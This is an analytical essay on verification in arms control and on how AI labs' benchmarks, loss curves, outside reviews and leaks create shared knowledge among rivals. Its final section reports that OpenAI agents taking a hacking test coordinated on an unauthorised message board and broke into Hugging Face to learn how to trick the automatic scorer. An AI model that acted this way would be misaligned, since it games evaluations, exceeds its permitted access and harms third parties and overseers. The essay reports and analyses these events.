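Suppose peace is worth 10 to the two countries together. An arms race destroys 1 of this, leaving 6 for A and 3 for B. In each period B can spend 0.2 on a secret weapon, with a 10% chance of success, and having the weapon is worth 8. Both countries value the next period at 90% of the current one. With these invented payoffs, Coe and Vaynman's formulas give the following results:

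| What inspectors learn beyond compliance | A's payoff from an arms race | B's payoff from an arms race | Chance of catching an attempt that the deal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 20% |
| A little | 6.5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| A lot | 7 | 2 | No deal is possible |

If A's satellites already have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, the countries can make a deal without inspectors, like SALT I. Otherwise they need inspectors, who may weaken B. In the second row, B gains more from a secret weapon because its position without one is worse, so A has to watch B more closely.

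In the third row, the deal would fail even if inspectors caught every violation. B could expel them and start arming, which is worth about 3.3 to B, so the deal has to give B at least that much. That leaves at most 6.7 for A, but A would get 7 by turning on B.

Without this trade-off between transparency and security, some deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. A state can also have reasons for secrecy other than hiding an arms programme. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that without a deal, B keeps inspectors out even when it is common knowledge that B will try to arm, because openness would weaken B in a conflict.

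The model compares hidden with public information. In the model, whatever A detects becomes known to both countries, and B knows how likely A is to detect an attempt. Real governments hide how good their satellites are, so a country may cheat because it underestimates its rival's satellites. A lab might likewise cheat if it overestimated how long its rival would take to detect the cheating.

### Warships, palaces and missile factories

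Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and stood in open shipyards where spies and reporters could see them. They never agreed to limit armies or aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so France wanted inspections, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had become. Ministers also feared that inspections would lead France, an ally, to conclude that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless.

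Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him, and inspectors wanted to see palaces where he lived. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials mostly did not understand how much he feared the inspections, so they took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons.

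Coe and Vaynman are too confident in concluding that, without the trade-off, inspections would have reassured Washington and prevented the 2003 war. A government that wanted Saddam gone might not have accepted a deal that kept him in power, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Their best example of a solution is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. The Soviet Union built the banned SS-20 in the same factory as the permitted SS-25. American negotiators had once proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", until officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. Engineers then designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured a missile's second stage through its closed canister. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second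 stages, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without learning how the SS-25 worked.

Soviet politics had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and his advisers decided that the generals were mostly hiding disorder. The head of the Soviet general staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", but the politicians outvoted him. Vaynman argues in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (summarised by New Books Network, 2026), that political upheaval at home can itself make arms control possible.

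The comparison between SALT I and a failed American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile numbers has a similar weakness. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites. But the 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union far behind, while by 1972 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. The trade-off clearly worried the officials in all these negotiations, but these cases do not show how often it decided the outcome.

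### Showing a weapon but hiding how it works

Some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make them quieter. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use this case to describe the dilemma that a secret weapon cannot deter anyone who has not heard of it, but revealing it may destroy its value.

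Earlier research emphasised the reasons for keeping such weapons secret, but Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that governments in a long peacetime competition sometimes gain more by revealing them. Governments are more likely to reveal a weapon if they have another way to achieve the same effect and if the rival may struggle to counter it.

In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to expose Moscow's lies about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. By contrast, the United States reportedly hid a programme for jamming Soviet military command systems, because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses cheaply. These examples fit the theory, but the evidence for secret programmes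 comes from the minority that have since become public, and may omit those that governments concealed successfully.

A government can also reveal what a weapon does while keeping its design private, so the weapon's existence can become common knowledge. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false technical information. By 1988 the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure and adds that extreme secrecy has a military drawback, because crews cannot practise with a weapon they must never show.

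### What carries over to software

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. AI falls between the two. A data centre is as visible as a shipyard, but satellite images cannot show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The trained model is a file that its owner can copy and move. Like SALT I, an agreement that relied only on satellites would have to limit what satellites can see, so it could restrict data centres but not how their computers are used.

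Much the same computers and models serve civilian and military purposes, a problem that aircraft also posed between the wars. Strict limits would also sacrifice civilian benefits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this dilemma for dual-use technology in general.

Transparency is probably more dangerous for an AI lab than for a shipbuilder. A country whose inspectors learned a warship's design still needed a shipyard and several years to copy it, whereas a rival lab that learned a better training method might use it within weeks on computers it already owned. In the model, this raises the rival's payoff from breaking the agreement, and a fairly small rise was enough to make the deal in the table impossible.

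Green and Long's examples mostly involve a rival finding a countermeasure. That risk applies directly to AI systems that break into computers, because their owners can repair a flaw once someone reveals it. For most other AI capabilities, the greater risk is that rivals will copy them. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised the spread of technology in *Correspondence*, their exchange with Green and Long. A lab that shows its model can do something hard reveals that the problem is solvable, even if it hides the method. If the lab also releases the model, rivals can train their own models on its answers. Partial disclosure therefore protects a lab less well than it protected the makers of stealth aircraft.

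The INF scanner suggests a safer kind of disclosure, and some proposals to verify a slowdown in AI have a similar aim. A lab could let an evaluator run a fixed test and publish only whether the model passed. But while the Soviet Union could not change a missile's second stage on its way through the gate, a lab could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or improve the model the next day. Verification would therefore also require confirming which model the evaluator had tested and whether the lab was still using it.

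Coe and Vaynman suggest third parties as one way around the trade-off. An outside evaluator could see more than it reports, but both rivals must trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq is a warning that this trust can be broken. A lab that suspects an evaluator of passing secrets to a rival has reason to refuse access, even if it is keeping the agreement.

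Staying silent about a weapon, as Israel does about its nuclear bombs, suits governments better than companies. An undeclared bomb can deter enemies as long as they believe it exists, but a lab has to show customers and investors what its models can do. A government could more easily leave a secret military AI system unacknowledged, and its rivals might welcome an excuse not to respond. The rivals would then have no agreed way to find out whether the government had stopped improving the system.

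## What AI evaluations and disclosures make known, and to whom

AI labs can't be as secretive about their products as Israel has been about its nuclear weapons. They publish test scores to win customers, describe the risks of new models in long documents, and let some outsiders examine private data. When a lab puts a figure on its website, the publication soon becomes common knowledge among its rivals, but they may still disagree about whether the figure is right and what it implies about who is ahead.

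### Four tests

A disclosure makes a lab's capabilities common knowledge among its rivals only if it meets four tests:

1. All of them see it.
2. They see each other see it, or know that the others follow the same source.
3. They believe it.
4. They read it the same way.

The first three tests roughly match Lewis's three conditions for common knowledge, and the fourth matches his added premise that everyone draws the same conclusions from the same evidence. Each rival must also expect the others to believe the disclosure and interpret it the same way. If the head of lab A accepts a published score but thinks lab B dismisses it as marketing, she can't use the score to predict what lab B will do.

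| Disclosure | Who sees it | What rivals can check | What they may read differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's benchmark scores | Everyone | Scores of released models | How much a small lead matters |
| System card | Everyone | Little of the internal evidence | How serious the risks are |
| Independent test of a released model | Everyone | Most of it | Whether the tester got the best out of the model |
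| Independent review of internal models | Everyone sees the conclusions | Only the unredacted evidence | How far to trust the reviewer |
| Unpublished government test | The government and the developer | Nothing | What the silence means |
| Legally required incident report | The state that receives it | Nothing, unless the state publishes it | What the silence means |

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a score, and a system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. Rival labs read the scores and system cards, and know that the others do too. But if a government institute tests several labs' models and publishes nothing, it knows how they compare, while each lab knows at most its own result. The labs then know less than the two lab heads in the opening example, because the evaluator told those two that they were level.

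Disclosure laws can also leave rivals uninformed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but send incident reports to the state, as will New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. A framework commits a lab to certain precautions, but it doesn't show how capable the lab's models are.

### When the tests are too easy

A score that everyone sees and believes may still be uninformative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

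The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It predicts that the model will score 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on that benchmark, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the tasks right. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together so that the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

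Suppose two labs have models with capabilities of 175 and 180, and a is 0.2. On a benchmark with difficulty 175, they score 50% and 73%. On an older one with difficulty 150, they score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference of less than one question in 200. If the labs publish only the older result, it becomes common knowledge that their scores are nearly identical, but not whether the models are equally capable. Each lab may know how its own model does on harder private tests, but not how its rival's would do. This matters in several of the race models, where rivals who believe they are close take more risks.

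### Choosing what to publish

Developers decide which of their own scores to release. Suppose a lab's results on different benchmarks scatter around its model's true level with a standard deviation of 3 index points. If the lab runs ten benchmarks and publishes the best four, it overstates the model by about 2.7 points on average. Rivals who suspect this can correct for it, but the right correction depends on how many results the lab held back. They should subtract 0.9 points if the lab ran five benchmarks and 4.0 if it ran twenty. Two rivals who guess differently about that number could accept every published score as accurate and still disagree about how good the model is.

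To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are high or low. Developers can still train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI has some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so its index may understate how far these models trail the best closed ones. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, American officials who rely on the index may think Chinese labs are closer behind than they are.

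Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to draw out a model's abilities, for example by giving it better tools or more time. Anthropic has its own version of the index, on which its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI can test its own model at its best, so it may know that the three-point lead is overstated or doesn't exist. Although Anthropic published the comparison, the two labs have good reason to interpret it differently.

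Outside testers have the same difficulty. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 that METR ran in partnership with their developers, and evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) that it ran with no company involvement. METR may have got weaker performance from the Chinese models than their developers could. But the Chinese results are easier to believe in one respect, because any rival can download the models and repeat the tests. Benchmarking firms such as Artificial Analysis also let rivals compare public models without relying on the developers' figures.

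### What METR saw at Anthropic

Most of these tests cover released models, and developers' internal models are much harder for rivals to assess. Outside reviewers can help, though they sometimes give rivals reason to believe a developer less. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

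METR got much closer to the internal evidence later in the year. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

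The published part of the evidence is weaker than the headline. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the index has no natural unit of capability, so this estimate depends on how the difficulty of tasks is assumed to be distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader who saw only these figures could reasonably think that Anthropic had barely sped up.

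METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also relies on evidence that readers can't see. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted material. Rivals therefore have common knowledge of METR's verdict, but each has to decide how much to trust it.

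Rivals also learned from the redactions that Anthropic has data it thinks could help them move faster, and Anthropic knows they learned this. The players in Intelligence Rising responded to this kind of secrecy largely by spying.

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public description was not clearly false, but a rival who read it could easily have thought the speed-up was much smaller.

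Even the published verdict affected people differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he changed his mind only slightly because he had already expected the acceleration. He was surprised that many others, including METR's own staff, had not. There is no documented case of a rival lab changing its plans because of the assessment.

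### Two loss curves

On 22 November OpenAI disclosed information about pretraining loss, which labs usually keep secret. In pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly they predict it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing the same for every token in a test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results.

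In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, which means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. The loss was 0.761 (47%) for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 (48%) for an unreleased model from November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss of the released models had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

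Everyone could see the same points on the graph, but they disagreed about what had caused the bend. The LessWrong user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information could explain most of it. In gw's account, OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be a measurement artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admitted its test sample was small.

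Which of these readings is right would matter to a rival deciding how fast to go. A lab that keeps to its old pace will fall further behind every month if OpenAI has permanently accelerated, but will fall behind only once if OpenAI has used up a stock of old ideas. OpenAI's staff probably know which is closer to the truth, but rivals can't tell from the graph alone.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he did so because he wanted labs to agree on common limits based partly on loss. Commentators quickly called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that he was "responding in kind".

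This is the clearest documented case of a rival responding to a disclosure. OpenAI gave up some secrecy, and Anthropic matched it with a disclosure of its own instead of just exploiting what it had learned. The exchange resembles the small, visible concession that might help rivals find out whether they are in a perceptual dilemma. Neither post is evidence that a lab changed its speed because of the other's curve. Anthropic did postpone its next pretraining run between the two posts, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wanted in law. When 机器之心 reported on Kaplan's post, people were still urging Google to join in.

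After the exchange, it was common knowledge that both labs had made rapid progress in pretraining during 2026 and that both had unreleased models with lower losses than their public ones. It was still not known which lab was ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Comparing Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 with Astra's 0.761 is therefore meaningless. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says an outside body could probably make losses comparable fairly easily by testing every lab's models on a shared dataset.

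A shared dataset would still miss much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. These are Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Someone who saw only the losses would have thought o3 was about as good as GPT-4o and worse than GPT-4.5. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

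Loss figures may also become less believable if labs adopt Pachocki's limits. A lab that wants to impress people now has reason to report a low loss, but under a limit it would want to report a high one, which is easy to arrange. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because the calculation takes the logarithm of zero. They expect auditors to catch such an obvious trick but worry about subtler ones. Kaplan argues, in 机器之心's summary, that customers don't pay for a low loss, so raising it costs a lab almost nothing. A lab that wanted to look weak on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie.

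### How far ahead are the internal models?

Kaplan's post also gave scores for three Claude models that Anthropic had not released. This table compares them with Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model when Kaplan wrote, using the figures 机器之心 reported. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the index and has a loss of 0.237.

| Internal model | Score on the index | Compared with Fable 5.2 | Pretraining loss | Compared with Fable 5.2 |
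|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 175.8 | 3.6 behind | 0.238 | 0.001 worse |
| September 2026 | 181.8 | 2.4 ahead | 0.231 | 0.006 better |
| November 2026 | 186.3 | 6.9 ahead | 0.225 | 0.012 better |

The August model almost matched Fable 5.2 on loss but scored 3.6 points lower on the index. Two rivals could read the same post and form different ideas of how much Anthropic was holding back, depending on which measure they trusted.

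Other estimates of the gap vary too. Brinton (2026) derived an average gap of about five index points from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had published some internal scores under labels such as "Model 2" that didn't identify the models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of these models had the same dates as public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. They may have been different versions of those public models, in which case their scores are weak evidence of how far ahead a new internal model can be.

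Observers can also disagree about how to convert points into time. dprkay put Anthropic's recent progress at 29 points a year, and at that rate the November lead of 6.9 points equals almost three months. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's best models improved by about 13 points a year between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. At that rate, the same lead would equal more than six months.

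The two versions of the index are not interchangeable either. Anthropic's uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and has little overlap with outside data, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 147 on Epoch AI's. The difference is small for o3, an old model that many people have tested, but nobody outside Anthropic can make the same comparison for Anthropic's newest internal model.

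Hidden models can also distort the trend that rivals see. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in April 2026, and that its rate otherwise didn't change. That argument is hard to sustain once the internal models are included. A rival that relied on public releases could therefore have been wrong about both how advanced Anthropic's models were and how fast they were improving.

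The main doubt now is about OpenAI, which has published its internal model's loss but not a score that Anthropic could place on Anthropic's index. Anthropic has told OpenAI more about its best model's abilities than OpenAI has disclosed in return. Fudenberg and Koh model hidden progress because of METR's work on the gap between public and internal capabilities, and hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators could narrow the gap by testing internal models before release.

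### How much computing power does a rival need?

Outsiders who can't examine a model often estimate how much computation its developer used to train it. On 4 December Kaplan wrote that estimates for Anthropic had typically been too high, and that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model. It is now common knowledge among rivals that Anthropic says it needed less computation than they had thought, but they don't know how much less, or which improvements in method made the difference.

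The news could encourage a lab that thought it had too few chips to train a frontier model, much as a rival's breakthrough can encourage a trailing competitor that has doubts in the contest that Bimpikis and colleagues modelled. However, Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need so much for experiments, reinforcement learning and making artificial training data. The figure for one training run excludes these uses. Kaplan's post was too recent for anyone to have documented a rival's response.

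SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 operations for the frontier models that trigger a developer's duties. If a capable model falls below that threshold, these laws may not require its developer to report on it, so governments may learn less about it. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 since June.

Chinese companies disclose less about their computing power, so outsiders estimate it from what they can see. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the American site that Epoch AI considers the world's largest. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took a week at Colossus 2 would take about 14 weeks at Horinger.

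Both governments can read Epoch AI's estimate and assume that the other has read it. But Huawei knows how many chips it has installed, so it can tell whether the estimate is right, while American readers cannot. Soviet leaders had the same advantage during the missile gap. If the estimate were too low, Huawei could correct it or say nothing, and its silence would be hard to interpret. There is no documented Chinese response.

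Even an accurate figure for Horinger would not show how far behind Chinese labs are, because it covers only one site and doesn't include which models Huawei's customers train there. Kaplan's disclosure makes computing capacity an even weaker guide to that gap, because a lab with 7% of a rival's capacity may still be able to train a strong model if training takes less computation than outsiders assumed.

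### A capability without a method

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced together that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies had told the US government first. They also moved their own switch to newer encryption standards up to the first half of 2027, and they say the weaknesses don't affect those standards.

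A joint statement is unusually good at creating common knowledge between the two companies that make it. If they had announced their discoveries separately, each might have wondered whether the other was exaggerating or had found something better. By signing the same document, each acknowledged that the other had a model capable of this kind of discovery. They did not learn from this whose model was stronger, and the public can't tell how much of their evidence they shared.

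Other rivals had more reason for doubt, since both companies benefit if people think their models are powerful. But The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The companies' earlier-than-planned switch of encryption systems is also evidence, because they would be unlikely to do that work for publicity alone.

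The companies revealed what their models could do but hid how, as the United States did with stealth aircraft. Hiding the method should slow down anyone hoping to copy the attack, but other labs and governments now know from the announcement that the attack exists, and some will look for it with their own models. The announcement also gives everyone who depends on the old algorithms a reason to replace them, which would make the discovery and any copy of it less valuable.

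The announcement was too recent for any response by another lab or a rival government to be on record. China's leaders now know that American officials learned of the weaknesses before they did, and American officials know that China's leaders know this. But China's leaders have not learned from the statement whether the weak algorithms protect any of their own systems, or whether the United States can already exploit them.

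## Leaks and public incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptography findings under their own names and chose what to reveal. No company vouches for an unconfirmed leak, so readers have to decide whether it is true and guess whether other readers believe it. Such a leak therefore rarely produces more than mutual knowledge.

### Confirmation, denial and silence

Suppose a newspaper, citing unnamed staff at lab A, reports that tests found the next generation of models to be dangerous. Labs B and C both read the report. Their payoffs are the same as in the electronic mail game. Racing is worth 0 and holding back alone is worth −3. Holding back together is worth 2 if the danger is real and −3 if it isn't.

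A lab that has only read the report thinks it is 50% likely to be true. Holding back is then worth at most 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the lab races. But each lab has a 50% chance of having a friend at lab A who will tell it the truth.

Suppose both have such a friend. Both then know the danger is real, so it is mutual knowledge. But B thinks there is only a 50% chance that C has a friend at lab A, and C would race without one. Holding back is therefore worth at most −0.5 to B, and the same is true for C, so both race. If lab A publicly confirms the report, this doubt disappears and they can both hold back.

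A false denial can change what a lab does even if the lab knows the denial is false. Suppose the newspaper's good record leads readers without a friend at lab A to think its report is 80% likely to be true. Both labs could then hold back, because even a lab without a friend would expect a payoff of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 from doing so. If lab A denies the report and that probability falls to 50%, a lab without a friend races. A lab with a friend now races too, because its rival may have believed the denial.

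The meaning of a lab's silence about a report depends on the lab's usual practice. If lab A always denies false reports, its failure to deny a report effectively confirms it. If it never comments on reports, its silence reveals nothing, so a lab with secrets has good reason to adopt that policy. Rivals who disagree about lab A's usual practice will draw different conclusions from the same silence.

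### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, in a planned release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Until then, only DeepSeek and anyone it had told knew how good the model was. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on five of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Rivals could download the model and test its performance themselves, but it was harder for them to check whether it had cost as little to build as people claimed.

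The strongest reaction came on 27 January, a week after R1 became available to anyone. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% that day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. The same day, Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the venture capitalist's comparison with the Soviet satellite. A notice from UTS (2025), an Australian university, shows that by 25 January WIRED had already explained how DeepSeek made the model.

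There was little new to learn about R1 on the day of the crash. Investors may have sold because they saw that other investors had noticed R1, in which case common knowledge moved the market more than the facts did. Alternatively, most of them may not have heard of R1 until that weekend. The fall in share prices fits both explanations.

On 28 January OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called DeepSeek's R1 impressive and promised that "we will pull up some releases". TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* reproduces the post, in which a developer said publicly that a rival's model would make it move faster.

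Other claims about R1 and the race were inferences. Three more Chinese labs announced strong models at about the same time, and CSIS, an American think tank, thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the releases. But the approaching Lunar New Year gave every Chinese company the same reason to finish its work in January. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* counts the comparison of R1 to Sputnik among the most alarmist comments. A year later Siegler, in *DeepSought*, described R1 as a "Sputnik Moment" that had fizzled out.

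### The Mythos draft

In March 2026 Anthropic's staff and a few early customers knew that the company had trained a model called Claude Mythos. Its rivals could have known too, because Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Two security researchers found the material, and Nolan (2026) reported the story in Fortune on 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

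Anthropic closed the store and confirmed the same day that it was testing a new model, its most capable so far, with advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. It blamed human error for the leak and called the files early drafts. Anthropic had written in the draft announcement that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", but it did not repeat this claim when it confirmed that the model existed.

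Within a day, it was close to common knowledge among the labs that Anthropic had a much better model than any it had released. But Anthropic could not know whether Mythos was ahead of OpenAI's unreleased models. Rivals also had more reason to discount the draft than they would an internal test report, because Anthropic had written it to promote a product.

Confirming part of a leak can also make the accompanying rumours more credible. According to *Claude Mythos*, a post on a personal blog, unverified claims that the model had 10 trillion parameters were circulating within 48 hours, while cybersecurity companies lost billions of dollars in market value. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that, days later, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. A rival who obtained the code could judge it directly,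 without wondering whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

Anthropic officially announced Mythos in April and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity coalition. The leak probably did not cause this cautious release, because the draft already contained a similar plan. Shortly afterwards OpenAI limited its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to a few organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it had its own reasons for caution. In February it had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable in cybersecurity.

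### The attack on Hugging Face

In the Mythos case, insiders knew the facts before the public did. But when in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face's public announcement. The date comes from that announcement and from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

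| Date | Event | Who knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | The agents organise and attack | Neither company |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke in | Neither company |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its data is affected | Neither company |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence in its own systems | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility | Everyone following the news |

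Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack but could not name the attacker. If OpenAI had kept quiet after 20 July, its rivals would have been left to suspect each other, a criminal group or a government. Its admission settled the question, because few readers would suspect a company of falsely claiming that its own models had committed a crime.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, while the agents were organising an attack it did not know about. Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so rivals learned about the abilities of an internal model they might otherwise never have heard of.

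For five weeks, the account that everyone shared of the attack on Hugging Face was wrong about the agents' main motive. OpenAI (2026) had said that the models had been trying to steal the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) then reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and within four hours had found a way to produce answers to any task without solving it. They worried that the automatic scorer would detect this. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

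Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI. But Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement with OpenAI covered only what the agents did and why. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. Rivals therefore have independent evidence about the agents, but have to rely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for information about the safeguards. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

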